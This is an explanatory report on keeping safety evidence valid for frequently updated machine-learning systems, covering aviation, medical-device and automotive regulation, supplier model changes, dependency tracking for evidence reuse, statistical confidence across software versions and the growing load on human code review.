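EASA's current guidance on machine learning covers only models that finish training before approval and then stay fixed, not models that keep learning in flight. The draft industry standard ARP6983/ED-324 has the same restriction. A developer can still collect data in flight, retrain the model on the ground and apply for a design change. The restriction is less of a burden for aviation than it would be for a website, since airlines are used to infrequent software updates. It also prevents two aircraft of the same type from gradually learning to behave differently, which would invalidate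 the test results for both.

### When the supplier changes the model

A developer that builds on somebody else's language model may have no say in what changes or when. Suppose a company's software drafts notes after medical consultations by sending transcripts to a supplier's model over the internet. If the supplier replaces the model, the notes can change even though the company hasn't altered its own code. As Lee and colleagues warn, the company then can't keep the system in the form it assessed.

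Legal responsibility stays with the company that sells the product. That company would also have trouble including the supplier's updates in a change plan, because a plan must list specific changes and the company does not know what the supplier will release next. FDA has had little experience with this problem. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of June 2026, FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI.

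A contract can require the supplier to give notice of changes, describe them and keep the old version running during a changeover. The AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and most of its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. But a small company may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms. Even a good contract provides no evidence that the next model is safe, and compensation for a breach comes after any harm.

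The company can also use version pinning, which means requesting a particular dated version of the model rather than the newest one. This prevents most unexpected changes. But the model runs on the supplier's computers, so the company can't calculate a fingerprint of the weights, and it may not learn of changes to the filters or hardware around the model. When the supplier retires an old version, the company has to change models by the supplier's deadline, even if its own evidence isn't ready.

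Regular re-testing can reveal changes that nobody announced. A company might run the same consultations through the software every night and count how many notes omit an allergy. This will catch large changes but may miss smaller ones. If the old model omitted the allergy in 1% of notes and the new one does so in 2%, a test of 200 notes has about a 24% chance of finding two omissions or fewer, when the old model would have averaged two. A test also detects only the faults it was designed to detect, and patients are exposed to the new model between the update and the next test.

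The company may use another language model to judge the notes, and that model can change too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for such judges, and proposes independent clinical evaluation of any update selected by one. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, suggesting that makers could rerun benchmarks after a modification. The discussion paper doesn't specify what evidence would justify an update selected by a judge.

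These measures work best together. Pinning gives the company time to test, the contract gives it warning, and re-testing can show whether the pinned version has stayed the same. If a wrong answer could seriously hurt someone, a copy of the model on the company's own servers is safer, because the company then decides when the model changes.

### One monthly update under each regime

Suppose a developer retrains a perception model every month on new images without changing the network's design, the sensors or the intended use. The model might analyse hospital scans, detect pedestrians for a driverless car or recognise a runway.

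| Regime | What the developer files for each version | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device without a plan | A new submission, if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | FDA | Target of 90 days for the most common route, not counting time spent waiting for the maker |
| US medical device with a plan | Nothing, if the version follows the plan and meets its limits; the maker keeps records | The maker | As long as its own tests |
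| Higher-risk EU medical device | A request for approval, if the change could affect safety or performance | Notified body | No general legal time limit |
| High-risk system under the EU AI Act | Nothing under the Act if the original assessment covered the retraining; otherwise a new assessment after a substantial modification | The provider, or a notified body for some products | No general legal time limit |
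| Driverless car under UN rules | Notice of a change to the approved system, with updated evidence | Approval authority | No standard period |
| Driverless car in the US | No application for federal approval | The manufacturer | No federal wait |
| Aircraft in the EU | An application for a major change; a minor one can stay inside an approved design organisation | EASA or the design organisation | Depends on the project |

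If a maker retrained its model every month and each version needed a 90-day review, three versions would be awaiting a decision at any time, and patients would always get a model at least three months old. In practice the maker would save up its improvements for one submission a year, or stop updating the model. A predetermined change control plan removes the wait, which helps when an update corrects a known fault, but nobody at FDA looks at the new results before patients depend on them.

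American carmakers have the most freedom, since they need no federal approval even for the first version. If a manufacturer finds that an update has created a safety defect, it must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days, but by then the software may be in every car in the fleet.

Under nearly all these regimes, the developer first decides whether a change is big enough to report. If it wrongly calls a change minor, it may never hear from the regulator, because there is no application to review. Auditors should therefore sample the changes that a developer decided not to report and check its reasons against the test results.

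## When can old evidence be reused?

When a developer changes a system, some old test results still apply to the new version. Others are stale, meaning something they depend on has changed. Engineers tell them apart through change impact analysis, in which they identify the claims and evidence that the change affects.

The basic method is to record what each result depends on, compare the new version with the old one, and repeat every test whose result depends on something that has changed. Suppose a night-time detection score depends on the model, the labelled night images and the program that calculates the score. The developer can reuse the score after changing only the brake controller, but must recalculate it if someone corrects the image labels, even though the model is the same.

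Reuse is safe only if the recorded dependencies include everything that can alter the result. Suppose the developer forgot to record the scoring program, and a colleague then fixes a bug that had counted some missed pedestrians as detections. The model and the images still match the record, so the release software reuses the old score, and the safety case overstates how many pedestrians the model detected.

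### Following a change through the argument

Claims in a safety case depend on other claims as well as on test results. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, an early account of the method, traces the effects of a change along the links in the diagram. Doubt about a piece of evidence spreads upwards to the claims it supports. A change of context also spreads downwards to every claim that relies on that context. For instance, if a carmaker adds night driving to the detector's operating domain, it has to reconsider every claim it tested only by day.

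In one example, a system counts as safe if its yearly probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000. The probability is estimated at 1.3 in 10,000 from a fault tree, which relies on an analysis of how the system's components fail. If the components fail more often in service than expected, every claim that depends on that analysis comes into doubt. But the estimated probability could be seven times higher and still be below the limit, so an engineer has to work out whether the claim that the system is safe still holds.

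If it has, the developer can improve the design, find more evidence or narrow the claim. When a retrained detector does worse in fog, the quickest repair may be to exclude fog from the operating domain. A repair is also a change, so it needs its own analysis. A second camera, for example, might slow down the computer that applies the brakes.

### Impact analysis in the 2010s

The best survey of everyday practice is more than a decade old. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) covers 97 practitioners in 28 countries, who responded between November 2013 and January 2014. Most of their analysis was manual. When a safety case changed, 56% worked out the effects entirely by hand, for instance by reading documents and asking colleagues, and 68% did so when assumptions or operating conditions changed. Half had found their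 tools inadequate in most or all of their projects.

Analyzing assumptions manually is risky because an assumption can become false while the software stays the same. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its engineers reused guidance software from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a different path, and its horizontal velocity was too large for one of the software's calculations.

The survey also suggests that some teams updated their evidence without revising the argument. About 29% of respondents said that changes had affected their safety cases in few or none of their projects, although the underlying requirements and test results changed often. Other explanations are possible, such as teams writing the safety case only after the changes were over. The respondents were also volunteers, recruited largely through LinkedIn groups.

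For *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016) interviewed 14 engineers at a maker of industrial control systems. The engineers spent roughly 50 to 100 hours a year on change impact analysis. For each change, they filled in a form with 12 questions, including which documents to revise and which tests to run. They had more trouble with the effects on requirements, documents and tests than with the effects on code, and tests that a change affected only indirectly were especially hard to identify. One engineer doubted his own answers and had no way to check them.

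Researchers have since proposed ways to automate more of this. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) tags the parts of a safety case so that an engineer can search for the evidence that a change invalidates. Srivastava's *R-BED* (2026) proposes attaching an expiry date, a list of dependencies and an exact system configuration to each piece of evidence. Depending on the size of a change, the evidence would stay valid, need review, need a new test or lapse. Srivastava has not tested the scheme in practice. Both proposals still rely on a complete list of dependencies.

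### When is a stored result valid?

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, define valid evidence precisely enough for software to check. A stored test result is valid for a new version if:

- an authorised signer for that test has signed it;
- the test's own rules (its dependencies, maximum age and permitted signers) have not changed;
- the new version has the same intended use and setting;
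- the digital fingerprint of every declared dependency matches the new version;
- the result is not too old;
- the result is a pass.

In this design, a program called the planner chooses which tests to repeat. A separate release gate requires a valid result for every test that is mandatory at the system's level of risk. The gate doesn't use the planner's output, so a faulty planner can waste time or delay a release but can't cause a version to be released without the required evidence.

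Under these rules, reusing old results leads to the same release decision as repeating every test, provided that the declared dependencies are complete and the tests are repeatable. A test is repeatable if it always gives the same answer for the same inputs or uses the same statistical rule each time.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested this gate and two simpler gates on nine faulty releases. One of the simpler gates releases a version if it has passed every test the planner scheduled. The other checks that each mandatory test has a signed pass and that the version names the current policy, but it doesn't check who signed the pass or which version the result describes.

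| Fault in the release | Gate that relies on the planner | Gate that checks signatures | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness result comes from an old dataset | Releases | Releases | Stops |
| Evidence comes from a different deployment | Releases | Releases | Stops |
| Someone edits a failed privacy result into a pass | Releases | Stops | Stops |
| The model's developers sign their own test result | Releases | Releases | Stops |
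| Evidence is past its maximum age | Stops | Releases | Stops |
| The policy changed after the tests | Releases | Stops | Stops |
| The team declares too low a level of risk | Releases | Releases | Stops |
| A mandatory test never ran | Releases | Stops | Stops |
| An undeclared dependency changed | Releases | Releases | Releases |

The full gate stopped eight of the nine faults, while the signature gate stopped three and the planner-based gate stopped one. The full gate also released the two versions that reused evidence properly. Its stopping eight faults is weak evidence about real misconduct, because the same two people wrote the rules and the faults, and each fault it stopped breaks one of the rules directly. The results for the simpler gates are more useful, since many teams release software once all the scheduled tests have passed.

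The fault that got through involved a fairness test, which compares results for different groups of people. Someone had changed the definition of the groups, but it was not on the test's list of dependencies. Every fingerprint on the list matched, so the old result passed all three gates. The same could happen with a pedestrian detector if a team changed its definition of a child from under 12 to under 16 and kept its old figures for children.

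### A replay of 714 pipelines

To find out how often teams leave out a dependency, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool for machine-learning pipelines. A pipeline is a series of stages, such as preparing data, training a model and evaluating it. DVC keeps a list of each stage's dependencies and runs the stage again only if something on the list changes. The researchers examined 38,083 commits (saved sets of changes) from 714 pipelines and worked out which results DVC would have reused. They then used software to search the code, without running it, for program files and settings that a stage uses but does not list.

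Reuse avoided 83.4% of stage runs. But in 3.3% of commits, DVC would have reused at least one result after an unlisted program file or setting had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines. Stale results were most common in evaluation stages, which produce the results a safety case needs. In those stages, 4.9% of reused results were stale, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation.

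Incomplete lists were even more common than stale results. In the latest versions of the projects, 54% of the stages that run Python code used at least one of the project's own program files without listing it. This usually does no harm, because the unlisted file rarely changes unless something on the list changes too, so teams can go a long time without noticing the gap.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 of the flagged commits by hand. The missing dependency was real in 36, and the change had plausibly altered the result in 14. In one of those 14, someone had rewritten the instructions for an AI agent that the stage was meant to evaluate. If the sample is typical of the flagged commits, about 1.2% of all commits reused a result that a fresh run would probably have changed.

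Most of the gaps involved imports, where one program file uses code from another. Software can trace imports automatically and add them to the list. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared this with some stricter rules:

| What makes a stage run again | Stage runs avoided | Commits with stale results | The same, counting changes to the software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change to a listed dependency | 83.4% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
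| The above, or a change to imported code | 81.6% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| The above, or a change to the software environment | 73.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| A change to a listed dependency; after any unlisted change, everything runs again | 45.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Tracing imports is clearly worthwhile, since it reduces the saving by less than two percentage points. It is harder to decide how to treat the software environment, which includes the libraries a program relies on. A new library version may change every result or none, and no one can tell which by reading the code.

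The 0.4% figure is probably too good. The study's list of true dependencies came mostly from tracing imports, so a rule that traces imports was bound to do well against it. The study's method misses files whose names a program works out while running, as well as data stored outside the project. Many of the projects are also coursework or personal experiments, and a commit is a much smaller change than a release. A carmaker might keep better lists, or it might miss more dependencies because it has far more of them.

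Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also tried to confirm the problem by rerunning 40 of the flagged stages, before and after the change. Only three ran successfully and gave consistent results for the old version. One of these produced different output after the change because new settings had added 13 features to a dataset. DVC would have kept the old dataset. Four other stages gave different results when the researchers ran the same version twice. Most of the rest failed, often because a file or software package was missing. Three stages are too few to estimate how often stale results are wrong, but the failed and inconsistent runs suggest that many teams would struggle to reproduce their own evidence for an assessor.

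### The Cook County property valuations

One of the 714 pipelines estimates home values in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county assessor's office uses it to produce initial values for property tax. In January 2024 the office corrected one line in the program that evaluates the model. The old line capped each estimated value at 1 before the program calculated several statistics, including whether the assessments treat cheap and expensive homes alike. That cap would reduce the estimate for any ordinary house to 1. The new line made 1 the minimum instead.

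The evaluation stage did not list its own program as a dependency. The project's instructions were to run the pipeline with DVC, which would have kept the old statistics after that program changed. In August 2024 the maintainers added each stage's program to its dependencies. Of the 264 commits before that fix, 83 had stale results, including 50 with a stale evaluation. The replay found no stale results in the 141 commits after it.

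Staff may have rerun the evaluation by hand, so the office did not necessarily rely on wrong figures. But the evaluation stage of a maintained public system that affected homeowners lacked its most obvious dependency. The maintainers found and fixed the gap without the researchers' help, which is good evidence that the problem was real.

### Repeating a sample of old tests

A developer can look for missing dependencies by repeating some of the tests it would otherwise skip. If a fresh result differs from the stored one, something has changed that is not on the list of dependencies. This only works for repeatable tests, since a test that involves chance can give a different result when nothing has changed.

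The chance of finding a missing dependency depends on how many of the reused tests the developer repeats. If the developer repeats a random fraction *p* of them at each release, a missing dependency that makes one result wrong for *n* releases goes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With monthly releases and a 10% sample, it has a 28% chance of going undetected for a year.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla simulated this on the histories of the public pipelines. Repeating 10% of reused stages and adding each missing dependency this revealed reduced the number of commits with stale results by only 22%. That figure is based on the assumption that every stale result looks different when the stage runs again. Teams kept adding new files, so fixing one gap at a time never made the lists complete. Switching a project to automatic import tracing after the first discrepancy reduced the number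 of affected commits by 55%, and tracing imports from the start reduced it by 87%. A discrepancy is therefore best treated as a sign that the whole list is unreliable.

### Why retraining is harder

A small change to the data can affect every test of a learned component. Suppose a developer adds 500 images of people with umbrellas to a detector's training set of 50,000. The retrained detector may also behave differently with cyclists or children. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, point out that developers may be unable to predict such effects. Under current practice, the developer would have to repeat the whole AMLAS process and write a new safety case for the component.

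Dependency tracking still works here, but it saves much less. Every test of the detector depends on the model, so retraining makes all of those results out of date. The 83.4% saving in the public pipelines is a poor guide for a team that retrains every month, because 71% of the commits in those pipelines, many of which changed only documentation, required no stage to run again.

A better average score doesn't rule out new mistakes either. If the old detector found 9,500 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one finds 9,600, the new one may have gained 300 and lost 200. Researchers call these losses "negative flips". The developer has to compare the two versions image by image and find out whether the 200 lost pedestrians have something in common, such as using a wheelchair. The old test images are still useful for this comparison, even though the old score no longer applies.

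Picardi and colleagues suggest a middle way they call transfer assurance. In transfer learning, developers keep some layers of a neural network fixed and retrain the others. In transfer assurance, developers would likewise keep part of the safety case fixed and reassess the rest. This would reduce the work if they could show which claims depend only on the fixed layers. But each detection also passes through the retrained layers, so tests of the detector's final output would still become out of date. The proposal is a concept, and a person would still have to judge the impact of each change.

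Evidence from the old model could also be used to predict how the new one will behave. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, tested this with programs that zoom in on a screenshot before an AI model clicks on something. Zooming helped on one set of tasks and made no difference or did harm on another, so someone has to decide again whether to use it after a model change. To save time, the researchers gave the new model the zoomed views that the old model had chosen. This shortcut worked less well mainly when the old model had zoomed in on the wrong place.

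Keeping the old model's decisions gave the best possible score in three of four settings. But the experiment covered only two model changes, both to a larger model from the same company, and no program detectably switched between helpful and harmful. The main reason to test again is to detect such a switch, and the experiment can't show whether the shortcut would do that.

Miles driven with the old model raise a similar problem, for which *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) offers a statistical method.

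### What carries over

Retraining leaves much of the safety case intact. The table covers a case in which the developer retrains a pedestrian detector on additional images without changing its task, its network design or the rest of the car.

| Evidence | Still valid after retraining? | What the developer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Usually | Whether the new version can fail in a new way |
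| Checks on the existing training images | Yes | The new images, and any overlap with the test images |
| Qualification of the software tools | Yes, if the tools and their environment are the same | Versions, settings and libraries |
| Tests of the brakes and other unchanged parts | Yes, if the detector cannot affect the result | Timing and connections to the detector |
| Tests of the detector | No | Accuracy, robustness and the confidence threshold |
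| Tests of the whole braking system | No, if they depend on detections | The scenarios in which the car must brake, and those in which it must not |

The hazard analysis can be reused because the hazards come from what the car does. A missed pedestrian and an unnecessary emergency stop are as dangerous as before, although either may now be more or less likely. The new images may also reveal a hazard nobody had considered, such as the detector mistaking a person in a wheelchair for a parked bicycle.

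Checks on individual images can be reused after a model is retrained. If an engineer has confirmed the label on an old image, retraining doesn't make that label wrong. The check that training and test images are separate can't be reused when training images are added, because it depends on both sets, and a new training image may show a pedestrian who is also in the test set.

Tool qualification is formal assurance that a tool's output is suitable for its purpose. A program that correctly counted missed pedestrians last month should still do so this month if its software environment hasn't changed. In the public pipelines, 12% of commits changed files that describe this environment, so a developer can't assume that the tools have stayed the same.

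Limits enforced outside the model are especially valuable because tests of them can remain valid even after the model is completely replaced. Srivastava gives the example of a server that rejects refunds above a set amount, whatever the AI model requests. If the server and its settings are unchanged, and the new model has no other way to issue refunds, the old test still supports the claim about the maximum refund. It does not show whether the new model gives refunds to the right people.

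An unchanged part can also become unsuitable when the model it works with changes. For example, SMIRK's runtime check sometimes rejected a construction worker whom the detector had recognised. Suppose the team retrained the detector to recognise construction workers but left the check unchanged. The old test results for the check would still be accurate, but it would probably keep rejecting some of these workers, so the car could still fail to brake even if the new detector recognised every one.

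## How does the evidence burden grow with the rate of change?

A developer that releases more often has to repeat some of its tests more often. Each version also spends less time in use before the next one replaces it. This shorter time in use is a serious problem for claims that a failure is rare, because the most direct evidence for such a claim is a long period of operation without that failure.

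### How much failure-free operation is enough?

Exposure is the amount of operation, in hours, miles or uses, over which a failure could have shown up. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is then e<sup>−λt</sup>. To claim with confidence 1 − α that the rate is at most λ, a developer has to run the system for so long that a system with a rate of λ would have only a probability α of getting through by luck. Solving for *t* gives:

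*t* = −ln(α) / λ

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is almost exactly 3, so the developer needs about 3/λ hours without a failure. The driver-assistance architect's target of one failure in 100 million hours therefore requires about 300 million hours of failure-free driving.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Human drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that a driverless car does no worse, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

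Less serious harm is much easier to measure because it happens more often. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in the same year, so under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches that rate. But a company can't infer the death rate from the injury rate alone. A driverless car might have few minor collisions but still very occasionally fail to notice a person while travelling at high speed.

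In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues recall an older term, "ultra-high reliability", for targets that testing alone cannot show a system meets. They look for ways to combine operating experience with other evidence, such as the quality of the development process.

### Dividing the exposure among releases

The formula applies to one version in one kind of use. If a fleet drives 12 million hours in a year without a failure and its software stays the same, the company can claim a rate of at most one failure in 4 million hours. With 12 equally spaced releases, each version gets only 1 million hours, so the company can claim only that each fails at most 3 times in a million hours. For a fleet with *H* hours and *r* releases a year, the upper limit on each version's failure rate is 3*r*/*H* per hour, which rises in direct proportion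 to the number of releases.

The company can make even this claim only on the day it replaces the version, because that is when it completes the million hours. To show separately that every monthly version has no more than one failure per 100 million hours, it would need 3.6 billion hours of driving a year, which would take about 410,000 cars driving nonstop.

Frequent releases also give unsafe versions more chances to look safe. If a version that is only just unacceptable has a 5% chance of a clean record, the chance that at least one of 12 such versions has a clean record is 46%. To keep this chance below 5% for the whole year, a company needs about 5.5/λ hours for each version instead of 3/λ, or about 8.3/λ with 200 releases. This increase adds to the burden from lost exposure, though it is modest by comparison.

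Some guidance rules out counting the hours that earlier versions drove as evidence for a new version. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests can support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, a record of past use counts only if the system and conditions are identical.

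Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so experience with the old version is still relevant to the new one. It is hard to work out how much weaker that experience is as evidence about the new version.

### Carrying experience over from the old version

One answer is conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Few assessors can justify such a detailed starting point. With the conservative method, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The result is the lowest confidence produced by any starting point consistent with those beliefs.

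To carry experience over from the old version to the new one, the assessor needs a probability, usually written φ (phi), that the new version is no worse. Salako and colleagues say a high φ could be justified if, for example, the developer has corrected known faults or added an independent monitor that can stop the system. The remaining doubt, 1 − φ, should reflect how often similar changes have made a system less safe.

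The calculation is simplest when φ holds however safe the old version really was, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call "unconditional improvement". Let *p* be the highest acceptable probability of failure per trip, and ε a stricter target that the developers aimed for. After a practically unlimited failure-free record with the old version and *n* failure-free trips with the new one, the confidence that the new version meets *p* is at least:

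φ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> / [φ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − φ)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

Before the new version has made any trips, *n* is zero and the expression equals φ. Past experience can therefore raise confidence in the new version only as far as the assessor's confidence that the change did no harm. For example, let *p* be 1 in 1,000, ε be 1 in 10,000 and φ be 90%, and suppose the assessor was initially 80% confident that the developers had met the stricter target. The new version then needs about 1,730 failure-free trips to reach 95% confidence without the old record, and about 830 with it. The old record roughly halves the testing, but the company still has to test each new version.

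The benefit is also limited when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* considers a vehicle that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer, when fewer of the scenarios are dangerous. With the same numerical beliefs but a weaker form of the assumption, the paper equates 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios with about 120 summer ones. But its confidence figures, which rise from 84.4% to 89.9% with the winter evidence, suggest a gain closer to 550. On either figure, a winter scenario counts for much less than a summer one. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

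### When is "no worse than before" a safe assumption?

Beliefs about a change that seem similar can lead to very different results. Suppose a company replaces an old system with one built by a better process, and knows only that the better process produces the safer system nine times out of ten. If the old system has an extremely good record, this may be the one case in ten where the new system isn't safer. In an example from Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues, the confidence an assessor can guarantee for the new system rises until the old one has completed about 500 million uses without a failure, then falls. This doesn't happen with unconditional improvement, so an assessor has to ask exactly what the claim of improvement is based on.

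Using what is known about an old system as the starting point for assessing its replacement can be optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be no worse, as Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. In an invented example, the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 uses, and the new design turns the bad case into one failure in 1,000. After 1,000 failure-free tests, the chance that the new system is imperfect is still about 27%, because the rarer fault is harder to detect. Starting from the old probabilities would give about 0.004%, because a system that failed once in 100 uses would almost certainly have failed by then.

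Even a small doubt about a safety argument can raise the overall accident probability far above the figure the argument is meant to prove. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop on dependable computing, gives the example of a system with a "proved" accident probability of one in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the proof is wrong, and the true probability would then be one in 100, the overall probability is about one in 1,000. Strigini recommends a backup claim that holds even if the main argument fails. If separate evidence showed that the probability was at most one in 10,000 even if the proof is wrong, the overall probability would fall to about one in 100,000. For a frequently updated car, the backup claim might rest on a conventional speed limiter that the updates don't change.

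A retrained pedestrian detector is hard to treat as an unconditional improvement because it risks negative flips. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that using data from earlier versions of a learned component is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the component's behaviour well enough. That may be too pessimistic for an update with a narrow, well-tested effect, but the developer still needs some basis for φ.

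The company can use its update history to find out whether past updates made common errors more frequent, but usually not whether one of them doubled the rate of a failure that happens once in 100 million hours, because no version drove for nearly long enough. The belief that makes old experience useful therefore depends partly on a comparison that nobody could make.

Doubt also accumulates over several releases. If each monthly update independently has a 95% chance of being no worse than the version before it, the chance that a year's 12 updates all meet that standard is only 54%. The latest version could still be safer than the first, because a later update may repair earlier damage, but the assessor can't assume this. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues described their results as a step towards handling many successive changes, but did not solve the general problem.

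Old records are worth carrying over only if they are detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can override a car's driving decisions. A log may record that the monitor made an error without recording whether it missed a danger or intervened for no reason. They find that an assessor using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious. Better logs would also record the software version and the driving conditions. Some errors take extra work to identify. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, engineers can tell whether the car needed to brake only by reconstructing what it would have done otherwise.

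### A simple model of repeated testing

Most evidence in a safety case doesn't come from millions of hours on the road. The burden of laboratory and simulator tests depends mainly on how often the team has to repeat them. A simple illustrative model, not taken from any of the studies, shows how the number of releases affects this burden.

Suppose a team makes *n* changes a year and divides them equally among *r* releases. Each change has a probability *p* of invalidating a given piece of evidence, independently of the other changes. The evidence survives a release only if none of the *n*/*r* changes in it affects it, so on average the team has to redo it this many times a year:

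*r*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*/*r*</sup>)

With 200 changes a year, the model gives these figures:

| Evidence | Chance that one change invalidates it | 4 releases | 12 releases | 52 releases | 200 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of one part, such as the timing of the brake controller | 2% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Test that involves several parts | 10% | 4.0 | 9.9 | 17.3 | 20 |
| Test of the whole vehicle | 100% | 4 | 12 | 52 | 200 |

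More frequent releases add little to the work of testing one part. Only about 4 of the 200 changes a year affect that part, so the team has to repeat the test at most about 4 times a year, however many releases it splits the changes into. If every change invalidates a test, the team has to repeat it for every release, up to 200 times a year.

As releases become more frequent, a few whole-system tests can therefore account for most of the test runs. Suppose a safety case relies on 1,000 local tests and 50 tests of the whole vehicle. With 4 releases a year, the team runs about 2,700 tests, of which 7% are whole-vehicle tests. With 200 releases, it runs 14,000, of which 71% are whole-vehicle tests. The difference in testing time would probably be even greater, since testing a complete car tends to take longer than testing one part.

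Batching can save more than the model suggests, because the model assumes that changes are independent. In practice, a team may spend a month on the brakes and then not touch them for a year. If all four relevant changes fall in the same quarter, a team with quarterly releases repeats the brake test once instead of the 2.5 times the model predicts, while a team that releases every change still repeats it 4 times.

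The model also relies on the team knowing which evidence each change affects. Even the public pipelines that avoided 83.4% of their stage runs sometimes reused results they should have recomputed. For a learned component, the evidence burden depends mainly on how often the team retrains it. A team that retrains its detector 12 times a year has to repeat the detector's tests 12 times, whether it makes 12 releases or 200.

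### Batching, modular design and automation

The simplest way to reduce the work is to batch changes into fewer releases. The team then has fewer versions to test, and each version gets more exposure. But batching also delays improvements, including corrections that prevent accidents. With quarterly releases, a finished correction waits more than six weeks on average. A sensible compromise is to batch ordinary changes and keep a faster route for urgent fixes, with tests chosen in advance. Batching alone can't provide enough evidence about rare failures. Even with quarterly releases, the fleet in the example could only demonstrate a rate of one failure in a million hours, which is still a hundred times too high.

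Modular design reduces the number of tests each change affects. If the developer defines and limits what passes between two parts, a change on one side is less likely to invalidate evidence on the other. In the model, halving that probability from 2% to 1% halves the maximum number of repeats of a local test, from 4 a year to 2. A clean interface helps less with a learned component, because retraining can change which pedestrians the detector misses without changing the format of its output.

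Military equipment particularly needs incremental certification because its parts age at very different speeds. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) describe a "lifecycle paradox" in which armed forces buy hardware for decades, while software patches follow a cycle of weeks or months and AI models may need updates within hours. They recommend modular systems and incremental certification, in which an assessor examines a change without starting over. Incremental certification is still mainly a plan, since the white paper schedules its demonstration for 2027 to 2029. The paper also promotes fortiss as a partner for this work.

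Automation makes each repeat faster but doesn't reduce the number of repeats. A team can run a simulator overnight on a thousand computers, so testing 200 releases may now be practical when it once wasn't. But automation can't speed up road testing. Simulation can replace some of it only if the developer has evidence that simulated failures resemble real ones, and a change to the car can undermine that evidence too.

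An automated gate also has to handle uncertain results. *Statistical Software Engineering with Tuned Variables* (Busany, 2026) describes a gate that can pass a new version, reject it or defer the decision. In the paper's example, a customer-support assistant answers 84% of 500 test questions correctly, and a replacement must be at least one percentage point better. One candidate gains two points, but its rate of biased answers may be as high as 6.2%, above the 5% limit, so the gate rejects it. Another appears to gain half a point, but the difference could be due to chance, so the gate defers the decision and the current version stays in use. Keeping the current version is a good default for frequent releases, because a team under pressure might otherwise treat "no clear difference" as a pass.

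Busany also sets different requirements for different kinds of change. If the team only adds a new model to the list of options, the evidence for the current version remains valid. If it replaces the test questions, it has to retest the current version before making any comparisons with it. If it changes the acceptance limits, it can first judge the existing results under the new limits. This is a position paper and doesn't test the gate in practice. It also leaves open how to correct for choosing the best of many candidates, which matters more as AI makes candidates easier to produce.

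### What happens to human review?

If a person has to approve every release, the approval work grows with the number of releases, as it would for a whole-vehicle test. An assessor who spends two days on each release needs 8 days a year for 4 releases and 400 days for 200, which is more than one person can work.

The best measurements of the effects of this kind of pressure come from ordinary business software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer asked its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

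The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

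As volume grew, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without a comment, and those approvals give an assessor nothing to examine.

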